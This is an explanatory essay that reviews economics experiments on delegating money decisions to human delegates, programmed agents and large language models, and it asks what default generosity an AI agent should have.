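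The risk for a user is that other people will exploit an agent that always cooperates, even if they like and trust it.

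## How generous are people when someone else divides their money for them?

Niszczota and Antoniou compared LLMs only with people who decided for themselves, and they don't list this as a limitation. Raters may therefore have scored the LLM lower in the dictator game because the decision was delegated, not because a machine made it. They might have rated a friend who kept £8 of £10 for the user just as low.

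Economists studied human delegates well before LLMs existed, mostly by measuring what happens to the money.

### Human delegates who compete for work

*Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010) reports three laboratory experiments in which people either divided money themselves or hired a delegate to do it. Recipients got significantly less when a delegate divided the money, and in many cases close to nothing.

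Hamman and colleagues had already described the first experiment in *Self-interest through agency* (2007). They recruited students in Pittsburgh to play the dictator game for 12 rounds, with $10 to divide in each. Some allocators chose the amounts themselves, while others had to use one of three delegates, who were also students. A computer assigned the delegates at random in the first round, and after that allocators could keep their delegate or switch. They saw only what their own delegate had given, and they couldn't instruct the delegate.

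A delegate's pay depended on how many allocators chose her, not on how much she gave away. She started with $5, gained 20 cents in each round for every allocator who chose her, and lost 10 cents for every one who didn't. She therefore had no direct reason to be stingy, but she had a reason to work out what allocators wanted.

| Round | Mean gift when the allocator chose | Mean gift when a delegate chose |
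|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.59 | $2.59 |
| 2 | $1.87 | $2.83 |
| 3 | $2.31 | $2.02 |
| 4 | $2.05 | $1.74 |
| 5 | $2.40 | $1.45 |
| 6 | $2.38 | $1.10 |
| 7 | $2.26 | $0.91 |
| 8 | $2.25 | $0.98 |

In the first round, delegates were exactly as generous with other people's money as allocators were with their own. *Deciding on behalf of others does not mitigate selfishness*, the title of a 2019 paper in *Economics Letters*, is consistent with this result. Human delegates don't seem to start out more or less generous than the people they act for.

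The gap appeared later, because allocators dropped generous delegates. They kept a delegate 90% of the time after she had given away less than $1, but only 39% of the time after she had given away $5. By round 5, the median gift through a delegate was 10 cents or less, compared with about $1.50 from allocators who chose for themselves. In two sessions the delegates were unusually generous from the start, and allocators kept switching without finding one who was reliably selfish. Hamman and colleagues expect that a larger pool of delegates with known reputations would have reduced giving further.

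In some sessions, allocators could go back to dividing the money themselves for the last four rounds. About 60% did so, and they then gave roughly 10 cents each time, so by then they were evidently willing to make the selfish choice themselves. Hamman and colleagues suggest that these people may have been ones who would have given little anyway, or that eight rounds of mostly small gifts may have made giving almost nothing seem normal.

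Delegating also made allocators feel less responsible for what recipients got. On a scale from -2 to 2, allocators who chose the amounts themselves mostly agreed that they felt responsible (0.73), while those who used delegates were close to neutral (-0.13). The delegates felt about as responsible (0.69) as allocators who chose the amounts themselves.

The recipients' answers come closest to the comparison that Niszczota and Antoniou left out. Recipients rated their treatment as less fair when a delegate had decided (-1.26, compared with -0.62). Smaller gifts explain part of this, but the difference remained significant after Hamman and colleagues adjusted for each recipient's average earnings. People may therefore think worse of the same sum when it comes through a delegate, even a human one. These recipients were judging 12 rounds of treatment rather than a single gift, and their own money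 was at stake, so bystanders may react differently.

### Blame for unfair splits and credit for fair ones

In a game studied by Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), an allocator can choose between two ways to divide points among four players, or leave the choice to a delegate. The fair split gives each player 5 points. The unfair split gives the allocator and the delegate 9 points each and the two recipients 1 point each. After the choice is made, the recipients can punish the allocator, the delegate or both. Allocators largely escaped punishment for an unfair split when the delegate had chosen it.

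Argenton, Potters and Yang (2022), in *Receiving Credit*, tested whether people get less credit for a fair choice when they delegate it. They replaced punishment with rewards, letting recipients add up to seven points to the other players' earnings, and ran the main version with 201 American students. Allocators got a smaller reward when the delegate chose the fair split than when they chose it themselves. The researchers also replicated Bartling and Fischbacher's result in a separate version with punishment.

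Recipients gave up nothing by rewarding, which is one difference between the two designs. They gave some points even after unfair splits, which Argenton and colleagues hadn't predicted, so a reward wasn't always a sign of approval.

Bartling and Fischbacher explain such results by asking how much each person's action changed the probability of the outcome. Suppose recipients think the allocator will choose the fair split herself with probability a and will delegate with probability d, and that the delegate would choose the fair split with probability b. Before anyone acts, the chance of a fair split is a + db. Once the allocator delegates, it is b, and once the delegate chooses the fair split, it is 1. If delegating raised the chance, the allocator's share of the credit is:

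(b − a − db) / (1 − a − db)

The delegate gets the rest of the credit. For example, if a = 0.3, d = 0.2 and b = 0.5, the chance of a fair split rises from 0.4 to 0.5 when the allocator delegates, and from 0.5 to 1 when the delegate chooses it. The allocator contributed 0.1 of the total rise of 0.6, so she gets a sixth of the credit. She would have got all of it if she had chosen the fair split herself, and none if delegating had lowered the chance of a fair split.

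To apply this theory to an AI delegate, we first have to decide what kind of thing the AI is. Bartling and Fischbacher assume that chance can't bear responsibility, so an allocator who lets a die decide is fully responsible for the result. If people think of an LLM as something like a die, its user gets all the credit and blame, but if they think of it as something like a person, the LLM gets most of it.

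*Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) reviews earlier experiments on this question, and their results are mixed. In one, observers rewarded people less for delegating to a machine than for delegating to a human. In another, people were punished less for a bad outcome if they had delegated the task to a machine rather than a human, which doesn't fit the idea that a machine is just a randomizing device, like a die. A third found no significant difference in how responsible people felt when they shared a decision with a machine or with another person.

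The theory might partly explain why the LLM scored 0.20 below the human for an equal split in the British ratings. A person who splits her own £10 equally gets all the credit for being fair, but a delegate who splits it for her shares that credit with her. A human delegate might therefore have scored lower too.

The low splits are harder to explain this way. Someone who keeps £8 for herself already bears all the blame, so a delegate who makes the same split can't be blamed more. If the LLM's lower scores for low splits come from delegation, they must come from a general dislike of delegates, which Hamman's recipients may have felt.

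Argenton and colleagues also cite two ultimatum game experiments in which responders accepted unfair offers more often from a human delegate than directly from the person the delegate represented. An LLM looks similar to a human delegate in this respect, since the American raters found it, if anything, slightly less appropriate to reject the lowest offers when they came from an LLM.

### Programming an agent in advance

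Hamman's allocators gave up control over the amount, but users of an AI agent can often keep it by telling the agent exactly what to do. *Social decisions and fairness change when people's interests are represented* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2018) reports four experiments with Americans recruited on Mechanical Turk. The experiments compared people who programmed a computer agent with people who dealt with the other side directly. The agents had almost no autonomy, and in the first three experiments they only carried out the decisions participants entered.

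Those three studies used the ultimatum game and the impunity game. In the impunity game, a responder who rejects an offer gets nothing, but the proposer still keeps her share. Players divided 20 tickets for a $30 lottery. In the fourth study, participants played a seller negotiating the price, warranty and financing of a batch of mobile phones with a scripted buyer who made almost no concessions.

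| Experiment | Participants | What de Melo and colleagues measured | Through an agent | Directly | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 197 | Average offer, out of 20 tickets | 7.22 | 6.39 | 2% |
| 2 | 198 | Accepted an offer of 2 or 3 tickets | 39% | 62% | 9% |
| 3 | 300 | Accepted an offer of 2 or 3 tickets | 45% | 60% | 3% |
| 4 | 96 | Reached a deal with the tough buyer | 23% | 44% | 5% |

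De Melo and colleagues conclude that people act more fairly through an agent, which is true if rejecting an unfair offer counts as fair behaviour, as they intend. Only the first of their four experiments measured how much people gave away. Scaled down to £10, people gave about £3.60 through an agent and £3.20 directly, and this effect was the smallest and least certain of the four (p = .043).

In the other three experiments, people who used an agent were tougher on someone who treated them badly. In the negotiation, they lowered their demands by 80 points on average, compared with 266 for people who negotiated directly, and ended with higher demands (484 points against 307, out of a possible 760). This toughness lost them lottery tickets, because a seller who didn't reach a deal got none.

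De Melo and colleagues' explanation is that programming an agent makes people think ahead. Someone who receives an offer of 2 tickets only has to decide about that offer. Someone who programs an agent has to decide what it should do with every offer from 0 to 20, and a norm such as equal division helps her to be consistent. The researchers tested this explanation in their third experiment by asking another group to fill in their response to every possible offer, with no agent involved. This group accepted 46% of the unfair offers, almost the same as people who programmed an agent (45%). So the effect seems to come from planning in advance rather than from using an agent.

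Comparison with better offers could also explain these results, and more simply. An offer of 2 tickets looks worse in a list that runs up to 20 than it does alone, and both planning groups saw that list. In the negotiation, people who programmed an agent also had to respond to examples of much better offers, which people who negotiated directly never saw. Those who programmed an agent may have held out because they expected the buyer to make a better offer.

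Neither explanation works as well for the first experiment, on giving. Proposers enter one offer whether they program an agent or play directly, so they have no long list of cases to think through. They may have thought more carefully because they were writing an instruction, but de Melo and colleagues tested their explanation only with responders.

They also left out the dictator game, because its recipient makes no decision. A more recent project by Inês Terrucha and Nils Köbis, designed for 3,200 participants, includes it, and RC Trust (2026), a German research centre, reports the first results. Participants either decided for themselves or used an AI agent that they controlled by writing rules, setting goals, choosing training data or writing a prompt for an LLM. In the dictator game, people made more prosocial choices through an agent than on their own. However, delegation reduced cooperation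 in the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and the snowdrift game (a related game about whether to cooperate).

The dictator game result supports de Melo and colleagues in the game that matters most here. The other three results suggest that using an agent doesn't make people kinder in general. In the stag hunt and the snowdrift game, a player's best choice depends on what she expects her partner to do, so people who delegate may think more about strategy in those games.

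De Melo and colleagues point out that users of an agent seem to be at a double disadvantage, giving more and receiving less. People were slightly more generous when acting through an agent, but others offered less to an agent than to a human (6.34 tickets against 7.27), even though a person stood to benefit in both cases.

### Bringing in ChatGPT

By contrast, Tontrup and Sprigman found in *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI* that allocators who involved ChatGPT in deciding how to divide $10 transferred significantly less money than those who didn't. About 35% of allocators involved it, although doing so made the experiment take much longer. ChatGPT then carried out the transfer by telling the recipient a code needed for payment.

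This doesn't prove that ChatGPT made allocators less generous, because they chose whether to use it. Those who already planned to keep the money may have been the ones who chose it. But Tontrup and Sprigman also found that prosocial people, who tend to care more about others' outcomes, were more likely to involve ChatGPT than selfish people were. This makes it less likely that the result simply reflects selfish people choosing ChatGPT. They argue that prosocial people feel worse about keeping the money, so they gain more from sharing responsibility for that decision.

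They also repeated the procedure with an ordinary computer program in place of ChatGPT, to separate the effect of involving an apparent moral agent from the effect of using any machine. Allocators who considered the AI more responsible were more likely to involve it. This agrees with the researchers' explanation, although allocators might also have called the AI responsible afterwards to excuse what they had done.

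Hüholt and Szech asked whether people would rather hand a moral decision to an AI or to a person. In two experiments, 5,639 people could choose between two real donations, a $5 mosquito net for one child or $7 of vitamin A supplements for seven children, or leave the choice to a delegate. In the first experiment, mostly with students in Karlsruhe, 17% delegated when the delegate was an AI and 6.75% when it was another participant. In the second, with larger samples from Germany and the US, the figures were 27.8% and 18.3%.

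Nothing in this choice affected the participants' own pay, so it isn't evidence about generosity. It does show that people can prefer an AI delegate to a human one, even though observers tend to disapprove of machines making moral decisions. (In Dvorak and colleagues' games, where money was at stake, people delegated about 40% of decisions to ChatGPT.)

Hüholt and Szech think that people use AI to get rid of responsibility. In the second experiment, people who delegated reported feeling less responsible, by about 0.76 points on a five-point scale, and the drop was 0.24 points larger with an AI than with a human delegate. People delegated to the AI more often when the donation was real than when it was hypothetical (29.7% against 25.9%), but they delegated to a human less often when it was real (15.9% against 20.7%). They also rated AI as slightly more capable of moral decisions when they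 faced a real decision and could pass it to an AI. Hüholt and Szech take this as a sign that people talk themselves into trusting the AI so that they can delegate with a clear conscience.

The reasons participants gave in the first experiment suggest a less cynical explanation, that many people chose the AI because they thought it would decide better. Among those who delegated to the AI, 44% wrote that it would make a better decision and 19% that they wanted to hand over responsibility. Among those who delegated to a person, the figures were 4% and 44%. But far fewer people delegated to a person, so the number who gave responsibility as their reason was similar in both groups, about 13 for the AI and 12 for a person. About 30 people thought the AI would decide better, and only one thought so of the human delegate.

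So most of the AI's extra appeal came from people who said they trusted its judgement. They may have been fooling themselves, as Hüholt and Szech suspect, but someone could sincerely think an AI is good at comparing two charities. Deciding how much of your own £10 to give away depends less on expert knowledge.

### What the user has to spell out

People seem to behave worse when they can get what they want from an agent without having to say it. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* summarises the clearest evidence, from a series of experiments by Köbis and colleagues (2025). Participants saw the result of a die roll and earned more for reporting a higher number. When they reported it themselves, 95% were honest. About 75% were honest when they wrote a rule telling a machine what to report for each roll, and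 around half were when they chose its training data. Only 12 to 16% were honest when they just had to set a slider between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

These percentages don't apply to the dictator game, because these people were lying to researchers rather than dividing money with a stranger. But the slider resembles the way many people would instruct an agent, since someone who would be embarrassed to type "give him £1 and keep £9" may be comfortable typing "get me a good deal".

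Hamman's allocators could express what they wanted even more vaguely. They never had to name an amount or a goal, because they could just drop any delegate who gave too much. De Melo's proposers, who had to enter the exact number of tickets, gave slightly more than people who played directly. Comparing the two studies mixes human and computer delegates and single and repeated decisions, so it supports the idea that people give less when they can be vague, but doesn't test it. Terrucha and Köbis's design could test it properly, since it uses rules, goals, training data and prompts in the same dictator game.

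Explicit instructions aren't enough to keep people honest or generous, though. A quarter of the people who wrote rules for the die-roll machine still cheated, about five times as many as when people reported the rolls themselves. It may matter whether the user can see the agent as sharing the blame. De Melo's agents only entered a number that the participant had chosen, so there was little to blame them for. In Tontrup and Sprigman's experiment, ChatGPT communicated with the recipient, and the allocators who used it tended to hold it more responsible. If this explains the difference, people may find it easier to be selfish through AI agents as the agents become more capable and seem more like they make their own decisions.

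A direct test would keep the instruction the same and change only how much the agent appears to decide. For example, two groups of allocators could each name the amount to give, one using a plain payment form and the other using an LLM that discusses the decision and then sends the money. The researchers would have to assign people to the groups at random so that those who want an excuse can't choose the LLM.

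Users who start out generous may not stay that way. RC Trust reports that participants in all four games were more likely to delegate again if delegation had earned them more than deciding for themselves. In the dictator game, whatever an agent gives away comes out of its user's earnings, so users who judge agents by those earnings will tend to abandon generous ones, as Hamman's allocators did. A user can also change the agent's instructions instead of replacing it, but if she has only told it to "be fair" or "look after my interests", the amount it gives depends on how the model interprets those words.

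## How generous are AI models when they divide money?

The British raters gave their highest marks to an LLM that split £10 equally, so a model that gives about half would meet their standard. Many models give about half in dictator games, well above the 28% that people give. But others give almost nothing, and some switch between the two when a researcher changes a few words of the prompt. In most of these tests, the model divides money on its own behalf rather than for a user.

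### Choosing for a user

*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) reports the clearest test of a model acting for someone else. The researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4o that it was a decision-making agent for a busy user, who might receive tokens worth a tenth of a cent each depending on its answer. They then gave it a set of economic problems, including dictator games with a random stranger. In January 2025, they had 300 Americans make most of the same choices for themselves and predict what the AI would choose for a user, with a bonus for predictions within 10% of the AI's average.

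| Decision | People, for themselves | People's prediction of the AI | GPT-4o, for a user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens given out of 100 | 27.3 | 31.7 | 48.9 |
| Tokens given out of 300 | 80.4 | 90.4 | 142.6 |
| Given out of 100, recipient gets double | 28.9 | 32.6 | 64.0 |
| Given out of 100, recipient gets half | 27.9 | 29.7 | 38.6 |
| Cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |

GPT-4o split the money almost equally in the ordinary games. The British raters would approve of that split, but GPT-4o gave away about 1.8 times as much of the user's money as people gave of their own.

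GPT-4o went further when each token given became two for the recipient. It gave 64 tokens, which left the user with 36 and the stranger with 128, while a gift of 33 would have left each with about 67. When the recipient got only half of each token, it gave 39, so the user kept 61 and the stranger got 19. It evidently wasn't equalizing outcomes. It gave more when each token was worth more to the recipient, whereas people gave about the same in all three versions.

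GPT-4o was much less generous in the prisoner's dilemma, where it nearly always betrayed the other player. Betrayal earned the user 10 more tokens whatever the other player did. So even if a model gives a stranger half of its user's money, it may not cooperate with a stranger in a prisoner's dilemma.

He and colleagues had GPT-4o answer without reasoning first, and calculated its average choice from the probabilities it gave to different answers. An agent that reasons before it pays someone might choose differently.

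### Ten models and five stakes

Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, tested ten models with five sums from 20 to 200,000 rupees. They asked each model the same question 150 times in every condition. Half of the prompts gave the model 493 rupees of existing wealth, and the rest gave it none. The table shows the average share given, with the five sums weighted equally.

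| Model | Dictator game | Lowest and highest average for a single sum | Ultimatum game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15% | 6% to 21% | 25% |
| GPT-4 | 49% | 48% to 50% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 43% to 48% | 35% |
| GPT-5.1 | 34% | 13% to 47% | 45% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 1% to 14% | 2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22% | 13% to 34% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 0% to 0.1% | 4% |
| Kimi K1.5 | 35% | 25% to 47% | 5% |
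| Claude Opus 4.1 | 3% | 0% to 10% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41% | 20% to 50% | 37% |

(The appendix identifies the models called GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 as GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, so those two labels may be wrong.)

The prompts strongly encouraged selfishness. They told the model to respond as if it were human, then pointed out that the smallest possible gift would earn it the most money. Polachek and colleagues took this wording from an ultimatum experiment in India, where it seems to have made people less generous too. Proposers there offered only 19% on average, compared with the usual 40%. The low gifts in the table may therefore show how readily a model follows suggestions in its prompt.

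Five models gave more in the dictator game than in the ultimatum game, even though only the ultimatum game lets the recipient reject an offer. Polachek and colleagues conclude that these models did not understand the difference. That may be true, but the ultimatum prompt also contained a longer argument for a low offer, including an explanation of why the recipient should accept anything above zero. A model that followed this argument would offer less in the ultimatum game even if it understood the rules.

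Newer models have since replaced all ten, and it's hard to guess from these results how much the newer ones would give. OpenAI's four models gave 15%, 49%, 46% and 34%, in order of release, and the two Claude models, tested in the same month, gave 3% and 41%.

### Its own money or the user's

In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) had six models propose how to divide sums from $10 to $10,000 in the ultimatum game. In some prompts the model had the money and played for itself, and in others a user had the money and asked the model how much to propose. The other player was a person or another AI. The researchers ran each combination 50 times and discarded incomplete or inconsistent answers.

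Araujo and Uhlig describe three patterns in the models' offers. Sometimes a model offered close to the minimum, as a player who cares only about money would. Sometimes it offered a human-like share, up to an equal split. Sometimes it offered well over half, which they call the "altruistic mode".

The first column of figures below gives their overall averages. The other two columns are approximate because each figure is the average of four sums of regression coefficients.

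| Model | Average offer, all versions | To a person, from its own money | To a person, from a user's money |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 33% | 50% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23% | 20% | 3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 8% | 18% | 4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% | 83% | 63% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 73% | 18% |
| Mistral 7B | 62% | 67% | 62% |

All six models offered a person less when the money was a user's than when it was their own, although the difference was small for DeepSeek and Mistral. Llama 3.3 70B offered nearly three quarters of its own money but advised a user to offer less than a fifth of hers, so testing it only with its own money would have greatly overestimated how much of a user's money it would give away.

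The low offers weren't necessarily good advice. Araujo and Uhlig estimated the cost to the user by assuming that people reject anything below 25%. By that estimate, GPT-5 mini's advice would lose the user about 92% of the most she could have earned, Gemma's would lose her all of it, and DeepSeek's near-equal splits would lose her about 31%. The assumption overstates the losses from low offers, since people accept some of them in practice, but a user with a stingy agent still risks getting nothing.

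The risk of rejection also helps explain the very high offers. In one answer, Mistral advised a user to keep $1 and offer $9 to another AI, saying that this would make acceptance likely. Many of the models' written explanations describe a generous offer as the safe choice, though Araujo and Uhlig warn that these explanations may not reflect how a model arrived at its answer. The risk of rejection can't fully explain the generosity, because models also give generously in the dictator game, where the recipient can't reject the offer.

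Several of these models are now out of date too. Meta has replaced Llama 3 with Llama 4, and OpenAI has released newer models than GPT-5 mini.

### Disguising the game

Economists at the US Federal Reserve and Stanford tested ten models that anyone can download and run (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026, *What Do LLMs Want?*). They used a version of the dictator game in which the allocator keeps everything if the recipient turns down the gift. Most models still offered close to half. The exceptions were Google's Gemma 3, which gave nothing, and Llama 4 Maverick, which usually gave little.

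To measure how strongly each model avoided unequal splits, Cook and colleagues adapted a formula by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt:

v = (1 − p) − α × max(1 − 2p, 0) − β × max(2p − 1, 0)

Here v is the value of a split to the allocator, p is the share she gives, α is how much she minds keeping more than half, and β is how much she minds giving more than half. Unlike Fehr and Schurtenberger's formula, this one can represent an allocator who dislikes being too generous.

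Suppose she raises her gift from 30% to 31%. She loses 0.01 in money, but the gap between the two shares shrinks by 0.02, which is worth 0.02α to her. If α is above 0.5, this increase is worthwhile, and so is every further one up to the equal split. Cook and colleagues estimate α at about 1.5 to 3.7 for every model except Maverick and Gemma. Maverick's α is about 0.2, and Gemma's gifts varied too little to estimate it. The researchers cite human averages of about 0.4 and 0.5 for the two parameters.

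This apparent preference for equality mostly disappeared when the researchers disguised the game. In one version, a currency trader can offer a buyer a discount on a holding. If the buyer declines, the trader sells at the full market price. The payoffs are the same as before, but both Llama 4 models gave nothing, and OLMo 2, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, went from giving about half to giving roughly a tenth or less.

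Cook and colleagues think the disguise works partly by keeping models from drawing on what they have read about these games. Some models do mention research on these games when they explain their choices in the ordinary dictator game. But the disguise also changes what counts as appropriate. Nobody expects a trader to sell currency at half price, and one who refused wouldn't seem selfish. The models may have been following the norm for trading, just as people judged and chose differently in Krupka and Weber's "bully" game.

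The cause may not matter much to a user. Her agent will deal with refunds, shared bills and prices more often than anything like a dictator game, so an equal split in the laboratory is weak evidence of what it will do with her money.

Cook and colleagues also had the models advise a player and reminded them that this player wanted as many points as possible. Mistral Small 3.1, Mistral Small 3.2 and Llama 4 Scout recommended giving 1% to 6%, compared with 44% to 51% when they were told they were the player. OLMo 2 and Microsoft's Phi 4 still recommended giving slightly more than half. So telling a model to look after someone's interests may reduce what it gives from about half to almost nothing, or it may have no effect. Because the adviser prompt changed both the model's role and its stated goal, we can't tell which made the difference.

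### Telling a preference from a reaction to wording

In dictator games run by Polachek and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave exactly 50% all 300 times when it had 200 rupees to divide, and exactly 20% all 300 times when it had 2,000 rupees. A researcher who had tested only the larger sum might have wrongly concluded that Sonnet firmly prefers to give a fifth. Repeating a prompt shows how random a model's answers are, but not whether a slightly different prompt would get the same answer.

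Repeating an instruction can change how much a model offers. Polachek and colleagues' prompts began by telling the model to respond as if it were human. When the researchers repeated this instruction near the end of the ultimatum prompt, Kimi K1.5's offers rose by about 30 percentage points and Opus's by about 21, while Sonnet's fell by about 7.

In *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025), Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues wrote ten neutral versions of the same dictator game and gave each version to a model ten times. Variation in a model's answers to the same wording is random, while a change in its average from one wording to another means the model is reacting to the wording. Researchers need both kinds of repetition because a model that always gives half has the same overall average as one that gives everything under five wordings and nothing under the other five.

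Next they changed one feature at a time. Some changes shouldn't matter, such as writing "BTC" instead of "Bitcoin". Others reasonably could matter, such as increasing the sum, since people tend to give a smaller share when more is at stake.

The eight models tested, all since superseded, were DeepSeek V3, Claude 3 Haiku, Grok 3 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3 70B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mixtral 8x7B. Most of them typically split the money equally. DeepSeek and Claude hardly moved from the equal split when the wording, sum or currency changed, so they are the most likely of the eight to have a stable preference. Gemini gave away much more when the prompt said "BTC" than when it said "Bitcoin". It also became more generous as the sum grew, whereas people become less generous.

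The researchers also varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company places before a user's message. Short prompts such as "You are a helpful assistant" made little difference to most models. The researchers also tested longer prompts associated with real chatbots. DeepSeek's prompt made several models noticeably more generous, including DeepSeek itself, which had been steady in the other tests. Grok's had a similar effect on Gemini and GPT-4.1 mini, while Claude's had little effect. Users rarely see these instructions and may not know that they affect how much of their money an agent gives away.

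One weakness of the study is that each model converted its own written answers into numbers. A model that misread its own answer would look less consistent than it was.

A model that passes all these tests might still be consistent only in dictator games. One way to check is to disguise the game, as Cook and colleagues did. Another is to test whether a model's choices in one situation predict its choices in another. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) did this in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, using three games in which individual and group interests conflict. The preferences that models showed in standard tests didn't consistently predict how they played these games, but estimates from one of the three games helped to predict choices in the others. So models seem to have some tendencies that carry over between situations,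 but a short test of generosity may not detect them.

### Looking inside a model

In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of generosity in the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that Meta has since superseded. The model gave 46.4% in the dictator game by default, 49.1% when the prompt called it "a generous decision maker" and 22.1% when the prompt called it a selfish one. The word "generous" barely changed its behaviour because it was already giving almost half.

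The researchers compared the model's activity under the two descriptions using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity into a large number of features, many of which correspond to recognisable ideas. They picked out the 2,048 features (about one in every 4,000) most closely linked to the difference between "generous" and "selfish". Some of these promoted words such as "split" and "equal", and others promoted "zero" and "minimal".

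Zhang and colleagues tested whether the features affected giving by keeping the "generous" prompt but setting some of the features to their values under the "selfish" one. Changing 328 features that tend to be active in tasks that require multi-step reasoning lowered giving by 10.3 percentage points. Changing a similar number of features linked to quick associations and emotional judgements lowered it by only 1.0 point, and a random selection of the remaining features lowered it by 0.6.

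They then used the features to steer the model towards generosity or selfishness while giving it a neutral prompt. This also worked in games they hadn't used to identify the features. In the trust game, the model normally sent the other player 16.4% of its money, but it sent 43.2% when steered towards generosity and 2.8% when steered towards selfishness. Steering hardly affected the model's answers to three short maths puzzles, so it wasn't just raising or lowering every number.

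This is good evidence that the model's giving in different games partly depends on the same internal features. It doesn't show that the model would give the same amount under a different prompt, since the researchers found the features by changing a single word, which halved the model's gifts. A developer could in principle adjust these features to set an agent's generosity directly, but Zhang and colleagues tested this on only one small model, and never with a user's money.

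### What people expect an AI to give

Participants in a study by He and colleagues expected GPT-4o to behave much like a person. In the 100-token game, their average prediction of the AI's gift was a fifth of the way from their own average gift to the AI's actual average. In all nine problems where the researchers could make this comparison, the average prediction was much closer to what people did than to what the AI did.

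Participants also tended to expect the AI to behave like them. For every extra token a person gave in the 100-token game, they predicted about 0.35 more from the AI. Generous people also predicted more generosity in a 200-token game that they hadn't played, so they weren't just repeating their earlier answers. People with more experience of AI were no more accurate. A separate group predicted other people's gifts much more accurately, guessing an average of 23.9 tokens when the actual average was 20.1.

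He and colleagues use a mathematical model to work out what these mistakes mean for delegation. In a simplified version, a user loses the square of the distance between the action she would want and the action that happens. She can study the decision herself, which costs her effort c, or act on a rough guess, with an expected loss of σ². If the AI misses by b, she notices only a fraction r of the miss, so she delegates when:

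r²b² < min(σ², c)

Suppose r = 0.2, as in the 100-token game, and σ² = 100. If the AI misses by 60, the user expects it to miss by 12. Her expected loss is 144, so she keeps the decision. If a better AI misses by only 40, she expects a miss of 8 and a loss of 64, so she delegates whenever the effort of studying the decision is equivalent to a loss of more than 64. Her actual loss is 1,600. The better AI leaves her worse off because its smaller error leads her to trust it by mistake.

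Assuming that an AI shares one's own tastes has a similar effect. In the full model, people with very unusual preferences can do better than people with slightly less unusual ones, because they realise that the AI won't suit them and so decide for themselves.

The average participant would have given away about £2.73 of £10, expected the AI to give £3.17 and saw it give £4.89. If her loss grows with the square of the difference between what the AI gives and what she would have given, as in the mathematical model, her loss would be about 24 times what she expected.

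Participants in the experiment predicted what an AI would do rather than delegating to it, and 100 tokens were worth only 10 cents, so people might think harder before handing over a larger sum. A newer model might also give what people expect. But He and colleagues argue that people will probably keep assuming that an AI shares their own preferences, since people with different preferences made different predictions about the same AI. A user who assumes this about a model as stingy as DeepSeek-R1 was in Polachek and colleagues' dictator game would instead overestimate its generosity, expecting it to give a stranger something when it would give nothing.

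## How generous should an AI agent be by default?

A default is what an agent does when its user hasn't told it what to do. Defaults about money already matter because some agents on sale can spend it. Fortune reported in December 2026, in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, that OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can make purchases through accounts their users connect. According to OpenAI (2026), users can also ask a Dot to store a payment card.

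An agent rarely has to decide how generous to be when it shops, because most purchases have a fixed price. But an agent that reads its user's email and pays her bills will also come across refunds, shared costs and requests for money. Its developer has to choose a default for these cases or accept whatever the model happens to do.

GPT-4o may be quite generous by default. In *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, Chen, Hansen and Lu report an estimate of 0.67 for how strongly it avoids ending up with more than the other player, nearly three times the human benchmark of 0.24. As in Cook and colleagues' formula, an allocator with a value above 0.5 should keep giving until the shares are equal, while one with a lower value and no other motive should give nothing. The estimate comes from other games, but it fits what He and colleagues found in the dictator game, where GPT-4o gave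 away about half of its user's money.

Developers can also change how generous a model is, at least in games. Chen and colleagues report that further training on a few hundred invented examples shifted GPT-4o's preferences towards pure self-interest or towards a moral rule, depending on the examples. Just telling the model to be self-interested had a modest effect.

### Why approval doesn't settle the matter

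The British raters considered an equal split the most appropriate thing for an LLM to do with £10. To conclude from this that an agent should split its user's money equally, we would need a further premise, such as that an agent should do whatever most people approve of. But most people can approve of something unfair, and these raters earned their bonus by predicting each other's answers, not by working out what is right.

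A more plausible premise is that users want their agents to follow the norms that most people share. This will often be true, but a user may want a larger share because she is short of money or because the other person already owes her £20. People may also approve of a rule for everyone's agents without wanting it in their own. Niszczota and Antoniou cite research that found people agreed a self-driving car should sacrifice its driver if this would save more lives, but were unwilling to own such a car. Someone who approves of equal splits might likewise prefer to buy an agent that keeps more for her.

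The ratings are still useful to a designer because users will have to answer for what their agents do, and the ratings give some idea of which actions would be hard to defend. Raters largely agreed that an allocator shouldn't keep everything, so an agent that does this without being asked could easily embarrass its user. Raters disagreed about giving everything away, so a designer can't appeal to a shared view on that question.

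Chen and colleagues suggest testing agents in games like these before release, and note that agents in different fields may need different preferences. Testers would vary the payoffs and descriptions, because otherwise a developer could pass the tests by training a model to recognise well-known games and play them fairly.

### The case for loyalty

In *AI loyalty*, Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020) argue that an AI assistant should put its user's interests first, as we expect of doctors, lawyers and other fiduciaries, who have a duty to act in their clients' interests. Aguirre and colleagues think an assistant could be even more loyal than a human fiduciary, because it has no salary or pride of its own to protect. They also expect loyalty to make assistants more useful, because people tell a trusted assistant more about themselves, which helps it serve them better.

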